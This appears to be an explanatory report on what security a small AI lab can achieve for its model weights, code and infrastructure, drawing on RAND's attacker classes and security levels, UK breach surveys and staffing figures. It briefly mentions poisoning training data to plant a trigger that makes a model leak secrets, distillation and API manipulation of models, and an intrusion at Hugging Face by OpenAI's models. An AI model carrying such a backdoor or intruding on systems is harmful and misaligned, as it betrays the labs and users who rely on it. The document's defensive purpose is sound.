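# What security a small AI lab can achieve for its model weights, code and research systems

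## What a small AI lab has to protect, and from whom

AI labs train large AI models. Their security staff try to stop others from stealing, altering or destroying those models and the research behind them. Most of the difficulty comes from the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

Weights are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

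The finished product is nonetheless a file of modest size. Take a model with 500 billion parameters (a parameter is one learned number) and suppose that each parameter takes two bytes of storage:

500,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

A portable drive from an electronics shop holds that much. Developers often reduce each parameter to a single byte to make a model cheaper to run, which halves its size.

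Customers pay to use the lab's model over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The weights therefore have to be on networked machines around the clock, and RAND treats this need for constant availability as a hard constraint on how far a commercial lab can isolate them.

A small lab here means an AI developer with roughly 100 to 1,000 staff that trains models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was such a lab in its early years, as was the French developer Mistral. Hugging Face is a borderline case because it trains some models but mainly hosts other people's. Headcount limits how many people a lab can spare for security much more than it limits the value of the lab's weights to a thief.

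### Weights, ideas and infrastructure

A thief who gets the weights needs very little else to use the model. RAND identified two further requirements, computing power and the model's architecture. In 2024 it put the cost of the computing power at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that rate, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief may be able to infer the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, from the weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that the thief could also remove the model's safeguards, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain the developer.

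Stolen research code and ideas are less immediately useful than stolen weights, but they may stay useful for longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. An outsider who had learned the core of that technique before its publication would not have had a working model, but could have improved every language model they went on to train, provided they had the computing power, data and engineers to train one. A group without those resources could still sell the idea to someone who had them. Ideas are also far smaller than weights, and some can be passed on in a few sentences of conversation.

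The lab also has to protect its research infrastructure, meaning the computing clusters, code repositories, build systems (which turn source code into running software), cloud accounts and staff laptops it uses to develop its models. An intruder here may reach both the weights and the code, and can also sabotage the lab's work, for example by deleting a half-finished training run or adding bad examples to the training data. Tampering can also be a way to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker might poison training data so that the finished model reveals research secrets when someone triggers it. Both RAND reports deal mainly with theft, however, and largely leave out tampering for other purposes. Reaching one of RAND's five security levels for model weights is therefore better evidence that a lab can resist theft than that it can resist sabotage.

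How much each asset matters depends on the lab's business. Mistral and Hugging Face publish the weights of many of their models, and once a model is public, there is no point in guarding copies of it against theft. Such a lab still has to protect its unreleased models and private code, and to make sure that the files people download are the ones it made.

### Five classes of attacker

A threat model describes what an organisation is protecting, from which attackers, and by which routes they might come. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls published work on attackers scattered and gives RAND's scale as one of the few examples. RAND consulted experts to develop the scale, which sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions in 2026. Each row below gives the rough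 upper limit of its class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | A hobbyist trying the same trick on thousands of targets |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access | A professional hacker working alone |
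| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | A well-known criminal hacking group |
| OC3 (insiders) | Usually one person with far fewer resources | Small | Legitimate access to sensitive systems | A disgruntled senior researcher |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover from a state | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
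| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | One of the few top-priority operations of a leading power |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several rows. A skilled hacking group that spreads a low-priority attack across many targets is running an OC2 operation, even if it could do more by focusing its effort. Insiders and crime syndicates are both in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although only some of the measures are the same.

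For a small lab, the step from OC3 to OC4 is the daunting one. An OC4 operation against a lab of 300 people would involve about 100 full-time attackers, or one for every three employees, most of whom don't work on security. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run operations of this size more than 100 times a year, so a lab could be targeted even if it isn't a top priority for any of them. An OC5 operation has as many people as the largest lab that still counts as small.

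These figures are rough, and the budgets probably make the defender look safer than it is, because a state that has already built its tools pays little extra to use them against one more target. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made hacking capabilities far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants with AI help had mostly struggled and showed no statistically significant gain. RAND's budgets and team sizes date from before this change, so an attacker with $1,000 may now belong a row or more further down the table. The scale also measures attackers by their staff and money, which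 makes it hard to place the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

At the upper end, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI labs face threats from nation states that no single company can handle alone. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge the firm's market. But Bengio and colleagues, who have nothing to sell, similarly write that private companies may lack the resources or the information to build adequate protection by themselves.

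### Three routes in

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 techniques an attacker might use to obtain a lab's secrets. In most of them, an outsider breaks in, an insider helps, or the attack comes through a supplier.

Outsiders often get in because somebody has left a password in a public file, put off a software update or set the wrong permissions on a storage folder, or because an employee has been tricked into handing over a login, known as social engineering. The experts in the 2026 RAND study judged exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and social engineering to be feasible for every class of attacker, including OC1, because they depend more on the defender's lapses than on the attacker's skill. Specialised equipment can also be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

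An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals, leaks or gives in to an attacker's coercion. Bribery and extortion are the familiar methods, but a patient attacker can also get its own candidate hired. RAND's experts in 2024 disagreed widely about many unconventional threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The experts in the 2026 study put human intelligence, which means recruiting people or sounding them out, at the top of their concerns. Much of that risk involves no disloyalty. A researcher can, for example, give away a valuable idea in conversation at a conference.

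Suppliers matter especially to a small lab because it buys or borrows so much of what it runs on, from rented computing to free code packages that strangers maintain. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through such a product or service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report high feasibility scores for software supply-chain attacks across all five attacker classes, but tampering with hardware is much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the physical access or manufacturing contacts. The May 2026 package attack on Mistral and OpenAI was a software supply-chain attack. Suppliers can also lose data they hold for a lab, however well the lab secures its own network. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers stole users' prompts from three companies that run AI models for customers. OpenRouter, which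 passes requests to such companies, responded by removing 125 of their endpoints (the addresses that receive requests) from its zero-data-retention list.

### From one laptop to the cluster

Real attacks use several techniques in sequence, and the defender has a chance to stop the attack at each step. Suppose an engineer at a small lab installs a code package that contains a hidden malicious program. The program now runs on the engineer's laptop with the engineer's permissions. Allowlisting, which lets a device run only software the lab has approved in advance, could have stopped the attack at this step.

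The program next looks for saved passwords, access keys, and the tokens that keep a browser logged in. The attacker can use these credentials to sign in to the code repository and the cloud account from another machine, and both systems will treat the attacker as the engineer. Credentials that expire within hours, or that work only from the engineer's own machine, are much less useful to the attacker. If the credentials don't work, the attacker can still copy whatever code the engineer was able to read, which may be all that a thief looking for research ideas needs.

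The weights usually take more work to reach. The engineer's account may not have permission to read them, so the attacker looks for one that does, often an account belonging to an automated process such as the build system. Giving every person and program only the access they need helps at this stage. Two-party authorisation, a rule that no one can perform a sensitive action alone, also helps, because the attacker so far controls only one person's identity. An attacker who wants to commit sabotage can stop at the build system and alter the software that the cluster will run.

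Finally, the attacker reaches the storage that holds the weights and has to copy them out of the lab's systems, which is called exfiltration. A terabyte is a conspicuous amount to move. An egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network, makes the copying take longer and gives the lab's staff more chance to notice it.

Attacks through insiders or suppliers skip the early steps of this chain. A researcher who already has permission to read the weights only has to copy them, and an attacker who compromises the cloud provider may not need the laptop. A lab that spends its whole security budget on laptops has therefore not prepared for attacks through insiders or suppliers.

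### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. They note other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

This clean record is decent evidence against frequent, clumsy theft by criminals, who would probably sell or publish what they took, but weak evidence against theft by intelligence services, which would keep quiet. State hacking groups often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

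Weights have certainly leaked by other means. In 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked irretrievably. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and copies were soon circulating online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had shared the weights willingly, but the recipients or people around them did not keep the files private. Better defences on the developers' own networks would not have prevented either leak.

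Distillation is a different kind of loss. It means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based AI firms of large-scale distillation campaigns against the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

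RAND counts distillation as a method of attack, but unlike weight theft, it gives attackers only an imitation of the model, which they must still pay to train. Their requests arrive through the same API that paying customers use, and the weights never leave the lab's servers, so an egress limit set to catch a terabyte of stolen weights would let the model's answers through. To detect distillation, a lab has to monitor how its customers use the model.

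## Security at ordinary small technology firms

A new AI lab starts with much the same defences as any other technology company of its size. It has laptops, cloud accounts and a few people who look after both. Some of the best figures on what ordinary companies do are in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research company Ipsos ran the survey for DSIT and the Home Office between August and December 2025. It questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone, and held 44 longer interviews with some of the businesses, charities and schools that took part.

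DSIT classes businesses with 50 to 249 staff as medium and those with 250 or more as large. A lab of 150 people would therefore be medium, and a lab of 300 would be large, the same category as national supermarket chains.

| Share of businesses that... | All | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| require multi-factor login for at least some systems | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
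| have a formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| review the risks from their immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |
| report controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | 65% | 69% |
| were victims of a cyber crime in the past year | 19% | 41% | 48% |

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code or a physical key. Only 155 large businesses took part, so the figures for them could be off by up to 8.5 percentage points. The answers also probably make firms' security look better than it is, because the person responsible for security at each firm gave them and nobody checked them. Several firms admitted in the longer interviews that they had never tested their incident plans, and a large manufacturer said it was very worried about its untested plan.

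In the information and communication sector, which includes software firms, 49% of businesses have an incident plan and 51% have a board member responsible for security. Across UK businesses of all sizes, the figures are 25% and 31%, which is the fair comparison because most UK businesses are tiny. Technology firms seem to take more care than others. More of them also notice attacks (63%), although the share that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in a year. DSIT suggests that the sector's defences may be improving, but the sample had only 81 firms, and another year's data would make that more convincing.

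The breach figures overstate how often attackers succeed, because DSIT counts failed attacks and most of the total is phishing, which here can mean only that a member of staff received a fraudulent email. Only 3% of large businesses reported that an outsider had got into their files or networks, while 6% reported unauthorised access by their own staff, some of it accidental. Of the large businesses that noticed any attack, 3% lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property, which is perhaps three firms in the sample. However, firms can report only what they notice, so these figures exclude undetected thefts, such as the copying of a code repository.

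Among medium and large businesses, the median reported cost of the most disruptive incident was £30, and the 95th percentile was £10,000. With losses this small, an ordinary firm would waste money by preparing for a foreign intelligence service. Such a firm's security habits are sensible for the risk it faces, but a lab that copies them faces a much larger risk.

### Cyber Essentials and an American counterpart

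Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for firms that have five basic technical controls. A firm can assess itself for the basic certificate, or pay for an outside technical assessment to get Cyber Essentials Plus. DSIT found that 35% of large businesses held the basic certificate, up from 21% a year earlier, and 12% held Cyber Essentials Plus.

The first defense is a firewall, which blocks connections from the internet to machines that have no reason to accept them. This stops attackers who scan the whole internet for machines they can reach. Firewalls restrict outgoing connections much less, so a malicious program on an employee's laptop can usually contact the attacker and send files out.

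Secure configuration means changing factory passwords and removing unneeded accounts and software. It protects against attackers who try the default password on every device they find, but it helps less when an engineer makes a storage folder public a month after the assessment.

User access control gives each person their own account and limits administrator rights to those who need them, so an attacker who steals an ordinary account can reach only what its owner could. At a lab, though, some ordinary accounts belong to researchers who are allowed to read the weights. The scheme does not require two-party authorisation, so a disloyal or compromised researcher can still act alone.

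A firm can protect against malware with antivirus software or with allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run. Antivirus software is less disruptive and catches known malware, but it can miss a new program that a capable attacker writes for a single target. Allowlisting is much stronger, but it irritates researchers who install new software every day.

The last control, patch management, requires firms to install important security updates within 14 days. This fixes publicly known flaws, which low-effort attacks rely on. It does not protect against flaws that the software's maker has yet to discover. It can even help a supply-chain attacker, since the firm will install a malicious update just as promptly.

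The five controls do not include supplier reviews, staff vetting or round-the-clock monitoring. The scheme aims to stop the most common attacks, and it is a reasonable way to do that. A manager at a medium-sized transport firm compared it to "making sure your door's locked when you leave the house". DSIT's 70% figure for large firms probably overstates how many would pass, because it is based on five survey questions, none of which covers the multi-factor login that the scheme requires for cloud services.

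The closest American equivalent is the first implementation group of the CIS Controls, a list of safeguards from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Version 8.1 has 153 safeguards, and the first group contains the 56 that the Center considers a minimum for every organisation, including small ones with little security expertise. They include most of what Cyber Essentials covers and add inventories of devices and software, backups, activity logs, staff training, a list of suppliers and a named person to handle incidents. A firm that followed them would have a better chance of detecting a break-in and recovering from it.

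Several measures that matter more to a lab appear only in the higher groups, including allowlisting, penetration testing (paying people to attack your systems) and most network monitoring. The two lists therefore have similar limits, and both mainly defend against attackers who don't care which firm they hit.

### What a SOC 2 report shows

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report. To produce one, an independent accountant examines the seller's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination must cover security, and the seller can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three months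 to a year.

The company decides which of its systems the report covers and largely writes its own controls. For example, one control might require managers to review everyone's access rights each quarter. The accountant asks for a sample of the reviews, finds them signed and dated, and records no exceptions. This is useful evidence that the firm does what it has promised. But quarterly reviews would still let an attacker use an engineer's stolen login token all quarter. The accountant also doesn't try to break in, so the report doesn't show whether anyone could.

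The security newsletter issue *Security Headcount Ratios + Hiring Plan, MCP Security, Compliance*, from tl;dr sec, summarises a critique by Justin Pagano, who argues that SOC 2 has never given enough assurance because its requirements are vague, its audit methods are outdated and its reports are static. He would like continuous measurement of whether controls work, with insurers offering discounts to firms that accept it. The same issue lists a free tool that guides firms through the screenshots they need to show their auditors.

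### Keys left in public code

None of the five Cyber Essentials controls would stop an engineer from pasting a password into public code, which is a common problem at AI companies. For its *Exposure Report* of November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz scanned companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private start-ups. It left out the few with no presence on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and found that 65% of the rest had leaked at least one verified secret, such as an access key or token.

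Wiz searched more thoroughly than a routine scan would, covering old versions of files, deleted copies of projects, and logs from automated processes. It also searched the personal accounts of companies' employees and contributors, and looked for types of AI service keys that standard tools often miss. One company leaked a secret despite having no public repositories and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation. Another had 60 public repositories and no leak that Wiz could find, which suggests that good key management can prevent leaks.

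In the worst example Wiz described, a single token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company Wiz did not name. Keys belonging to the company's employees also exposed training data for many private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to reach them or got no reply.

Wiz sells products that find this kind of leak, so it benefits from an alarming headline. Its examples are specific, though, and LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed the leaks it reported to them. The bigger limitation is that Wiz had no comparison group. It assumed from the start that any company with enough code on GitHub has exposed secrets, so the 65% figure may be as typical of software firms in general as of AI firms. Many companies on the list also build products on other companies' models and have no frontier weights to protect.

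### Security staff and budgets

There is no good public census of security teams at firms of 100 to 1,000 people. The most useful numbers come from Tad Whitaker, who interviewed security chiefs at companies including Datadog, HashiCorp and GitHub. According to tl;dr sec, he recommends one security employee for every 40 staff, plus one IT employee for every 100. He adjusts the security ratio according to how badly a breach at the firm could hurt its customers, from 1:29 for the most critical suppliers to 1:100 for the least critical. GitHub's security ratio was 1:40, and GitLab's was 1:24.

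| Total staff | Security staff at 1:100 | At 1:40 | At 1:29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 or 8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 34 |

Whitaker's interviewees work at well-known technology companies that employ a security chief, so the typical firm probably has less security in place. Many start-ups put off hiring security staff. *The First Security Hire Rule of Thumb* advises founders to wait until security is "an unavoidable distraction from scaling your business" and to let engineers handle it before then. This advice is risky for an AI lab, because its research may be worth stealing long before security becomes a distraction.

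IANS Research's *How Do You Compare?* (2025) gives an average security budget of $3.4 million for companies with revenue under $1 billion, starting at about $600,000 for the smallest group. IANS sells research and advice to security chiefs, and Artico Search, its partner on the budget surveys, recruits them, so both firms benefit from interest in the subject. The sample also leaves out companies without a security chief, which probably raises the average.

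If each security employee costs $200,000 a year, the $600,000 budget would pay for three people and no tools. The $3.4 million budget would pay for eight people and leave $1.8 million for tools, audits and contractors, but that figure is an average that includes many companies with far more than 300 staff.

Security teams are also growing slowly. In a 2025 IANS Research survey of 587 security chiefs, 47% of firms had kept their security team the same size and 45% had added people, compared with 67% that had added people in 2022 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*). A mature firm can manage without enlarging its team, but a lab that doubles its staff without adding to its security team halves the share of its staff who work on security.

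### The charge of "start-up security"

In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accused the leading labs of settling for roughly this baseline. He wrote that they compared their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should have compared it with that of national defence projects. He described thousands of people with access to important secrets, hardly any background checks, and researchers who talked too freely at parties. He pointed out that Google DeepMind, which could draw on Google's infrastructure, had placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4.

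Apart from the DeepMind rating, most of this is one well-placed person's account, without measurements to support it. His claim that labs could barely keep out "scriptkiddies", meaning amateurs who use other people's hacking tools, is hard to check. The Wiz scan gives it some support, since anyone patient enough to search GitHub could have found some of those keys. The claim is now out of date for at least one lab, since Anthropic has gone from two part-time security staff to its ASL-3 standard.

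Aschenbrenner thought private companies could do much better. His example was quantitative trading firms, which keep the secrets they make money from even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. He thought labs could reach a similar standard against routine economic espionage. But trading firms mostly worry about competitors, and he believed only a government could help labs withstand a state that had made them its top priority.

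In 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, who then worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, suggested that an ordinary small or medium-sized technology company couldn't stop a determined state, but that one making an extraordinary effort might. They regarded this as an untested hypothesis. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said the companies' security was not yet good enough, but he still thought the problem could be solved.

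All three agree that the ordinary standard is too low. They disagree about how well a company can protect itself without outside help, and the public record of theft can't settle that.

### A software firm of 300 people

A 300-person firm that sells business software over the internet, and is fairly typical of the better firms described above, has seven or eight security staff and three IT staff. This is generous staffing, since in about four in ten large UK businesses the person DSIT reached as most responsible for security was an IT director, manager or technician.

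The security team has to secure the firm's own product, watch for intrusions and deal with auditors and customers. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time employees before allowing for holidays. That would take more than half the team, so the firm pays an outside company to watch at night. This is sensible, but it gives the outside company access to the firm's systems, and there is a roughly even chance that nobody has formally reviewed the risks from suppliers.

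An ordinary small technology firm has respectable security tools. Employees log in with a second factor on company-managed laptops, and few employees have administrator rights. The laptops run antivirus software, and the firm backs up its data to the cloud. It has a SOC 2 report to show customers and an incident response plan, which it may never have rehearsed.

Suppose an engineer installs a poisoned code package. The antivirus software doesn't recognize the malicious program and lets it run. The program gets around multi-factor login by stealing a token that the browser received after the check. The outside company raises no alarm, because it sees an engineer's account reading code that the engineer often reads. If the attacker finds an administrator's key in that code, they can use it without a second person's approval. No egress limit slows the copying, because the firm's customers download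 large files all day.

This firm would stop most OC1 attacks (lone amateurs) and a fair number of OC2 attacks (lone professionals), especially when the attacker has easier targets. An OC3 group of experienced criminals would probably get in. Some of the firm's security team spend much of their week answering customers' security questionnaires, and an OC4 operation would have about twelve attackers for every member of the team.

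## RAND's five security levels for model weights

The usual scale for how much further a lab could go has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which also defined the attacker classes, matched each level to one class. For example, a lab at SL3 should be able to stop an OC3 attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since adapted the scale to research ideas.

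The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and six were government security specialists. The others were security experts from industry, former staff of frontier labs and two specialists in insider threats. The team combined the interviews with academic papers, government guidance and press reports of real attacks to compile a list of 38 "attack vectors", or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found a real case, if most experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret.

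Fifteen of the vectors are ordinary digital break-in methods. Seven are physical, ranging from a planted USB device to a military takeover. Five involve recruiting or pressuring people, five are specific to AI, and three go through suppliers. The last three are unusual ways of reaching data, such as picking up the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off.

### Reading the table of attacks

RAND asked its experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector and turned the answers into scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. Two of the 38 rows matter particularly to a small lab:

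| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising outside code that the lab builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee or otherwise winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each score is for a single operation by the most capable kind of attacker in the class against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

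In the first row, an amateur has at most a 20% chance of getting malicious code into the lab's software, and a lone professional has a 20–40% chance. A criminal group has a 60–80% chance, and either kind of state operation has more than 80%. The professional's score looks reassuring until several professionals try. If each has a 30% chance and five try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

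1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83%

The second row rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. Standard state operations score no higher than OC3 on bribery, and only top-priority operations exceed 80%.

RAND used these scores to place each defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Substantial defences against tampered code therefore start at SL2, and defences against bribery start at SL3. A lab that stops at SL2 has no specific defences against a bribed researcher, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

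Nine attacks in the table score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for states. They include planting a spy as a job candidate and getting past the locks and guards of a secure building. A lab that aims for SL3 can leave defenses against most of these attacks for later.

### What the levels mean

| Level | What the system should stop | Security team | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Possibly one person | None specified |
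| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target (OC2) | Qualified people on call at all hours, in-house or hired | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | About 100 people or more | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber powers (OC5) | No total given | 8 |

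An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if every other layer fails. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that can "likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

For each level, RAND lists a benchmark, the minimum set of measures its experts thought would meet the definition. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND doesn't price the measures or assign them to suppliers, so the last two columns of the tables below are a judgement about a 300-person lab that rents its computing from a large cloud provider. "Staff" means the time of people with security skills, and "speed" means lost research speed.

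### SL1: modern products, switched on

| Measure | What it hinders | Main cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centres | Theft of servers or tampering with them | Money | Cloud provider |
| 128-bit encryption of weights in storage and on the internet | Reading a stolen disk or intercepted traffic | Money | Cloud provider |
| Access controls and logs for weights and code | Browsing with any employee's account | Staff | Cloud provider's tools, own staff |
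| Multi-factor login, single sign-on, software that flags odd logins | Stolen or guessed passwords | Money | Bought |
| Firewall and antivirus software | Internet-wide scans, known malware | Money | Bought |
| Recent devices with built-in protections | Malware that hides in start-up software or corrupts memory | Money | Bought |
| Recovery tools that quickly remove a compromised device or account | An intruder who tries to stay | Money | Bought |
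| Updates within two weeks, or a month for difficult systems | Published software flaws | Staff | Own staff |
| Minimal permissions, password rules, no shared accounts or devices | Spreading from one stolen account | Staff | Own staff |
| A check on the reputation of important software | Malicious or neglected software | Speed (slight) | Own staff |
| Screen locks, training for new staff, sensitive data kept on company systems | Snooping, phishing, careless copying | Staff | Own staff |
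| Yearly internal review, basic incident response, following security news | Flaws and break-ins that nobody is looking for | Staff | Own staff |

The typical 300-person software firm already does nearly everything SL1 requires. RAND advises labs at this level to use standard products, because a home-made login system is more likely to create new flaws than to fix old ones. It warns that SL1 stops only the most trivial attackers.

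RAND also asks for "zero trust", an approach in which systems check each request instead of trusting everyone inside the company network. The US cyber agency CISA describes four stages of zero trust, which RAND assigns to SL1 through SL4 in order. Most companies begin at the SL1 stage, "Traditional".

### SL2: no blind spots

| Measure | What it hinders | Main cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted entry to data centres and visitor logs | Walking in | Money | Cloud provider |
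| 256-bit encryption, keys in a key-management system, encrypted transfers | Stolen disks, intercepted transfers, keys left in files | Money | Cloud provider |
| Logs of sensitive actions that nobody can edit | An intruder covering their tracks | Money | Cloud provider |
| Physical security keys for sensitive actions, used again after about a minute's pause | Phished codes, hijacked sessions | Money, speed | Bought |
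| Disk encryption, encrypted office traffic, email filters, linked detection tools | Lost laptops, eavesdropping, phishing, malware | Money | Bought |
| An outside penetration test and rewards for people who report flaws | Flaws the lab's own staff have missed | Money | Bought |
| A response team on call day and night | Break-ins at night and weekends | Money | Bought |
| Office guards, cameras, alarms and shredders | Theft from the office or its bins | Money | Bought |
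| Weights on servers only, with every copy tracked | Theft from a laptop or a forgotten copy | Speed | Own staff |
| Updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 on production systems | Published software flaws | Staff | Own staff |
| Regular removal of old permissions, strong passwords, a separate guest network | Spreading from one stolen account | Staff | Own staff |
| A list of all devices, with monitoring software on any that join the network | Stolen or unmanaged devices | Staff | Own staff |
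| A security review of each new supplier | Attacks through suppliers | Staff, speed | Own staff |
| Secure coding rules, monitoring of settings, continuous fixing of flaws | Bugs in the lab's own code, storage left open | Staff, speed | Own staff |
| Regular training, fake phishing emails, remote-work rules, public backing from managers | Social engineering | Staff | Own staff |
| A funded incident plan, with serious breaches reported to the police | Slow or confused responses | Staff | Own staff |
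| Hidden text ahead of each user's prompt, training on hostile examples | Manipulating the model through its API | Staff | Own staff |

A lab can buy much of what SL2 requires, and RAND's experts largely agreed on which measures belong in it. A 300-person lab with seven or eight security staff could probably run those measures if an outside company covered the night shifts. RAND considers the measures in the last row less reliable than the others because the field is so new.

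The rule about copies may meet the most resistance, because researchers like to copy a model to whichever machine is convenient, and under SL2 they can no longer use their laptops. Developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops in May 2025, according to *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of a task force on SL5 (Thiergart, 2025). A lab that does so hasn't met SL2, however good its other defences are. It also can't make much progress towards SL3, because it can't restrict access to copies it doesn't know about.

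### SL3: limits on trusted people

| Measure | What it hinders | Main cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cloud network and machines that no other customer uses | Attacks from another customer's software | Money | Cloud provider, at extra cost |
| Two locked or staffed barriers, hourly patrols, monthly searches for hidden devices | Intruders and planted equipment | Money | Cloud provider, at extra cost |
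| An elite outside red team (hired attackers) with code, designs and staff logins | Routes open to skilled outsiders and insiders | Money | Bought |
| Hardware from reviewed makers, a login for each device on the office network | Tampered or unknown devices | Money, staff | Bought |
| Weights in a few managed places, with several approvals for any new copy | Extra copies | Speed | Own staff |
| Restricted interfaces to the weights, built on very little outside code | Copying by an authorised user or someone posing as one | Speed, staff | Own staff |
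| Two-party authorisation for sensitive code, security review of sensitive actions, access that expires | One rogue or hijacked employee | Speed | Own staff |
| Spot checks and automatic alerts on traffic to and from the weights | Slow or unusual copying | Staff | Own staff |
| Blocking hostile queries, a limit on queries per customer, no unmonitored API | Distillation and attacks through the API | Staff | Own staff |
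| Regular searches for intruders, comparison of security software with a clean copy | Hidden intruders and hidden changes | Staff | Own staff |
| Critical updates within 2 days on personal devices and 7 on production systems | Newly published flaws | Staff, speed | Own staff |
| A list of all installed software, rules enforced by code, checks on every device | Risky programs, rules that people forget | Staff, speed | Own staff |
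| Suppliers with sensitive access as secure as the lab itself | Attacks through suppliers | Money, staff | Own staff |
| Background checks, extra screening every six months for people near the weights, training, easy reporting | Bribery, extortion, disgruntled staff | Staff | Own staff |
| Decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm | An intruder exploring the network | Staff | Own staff |
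| Continuous penetration tests, including of buildings, and a list of known risks | Flaws that appear after the yearly test | Staff | Own staff |
| US standards for contractors that hold sensitive government information | Gaps in the basics | Staff | Own staff |

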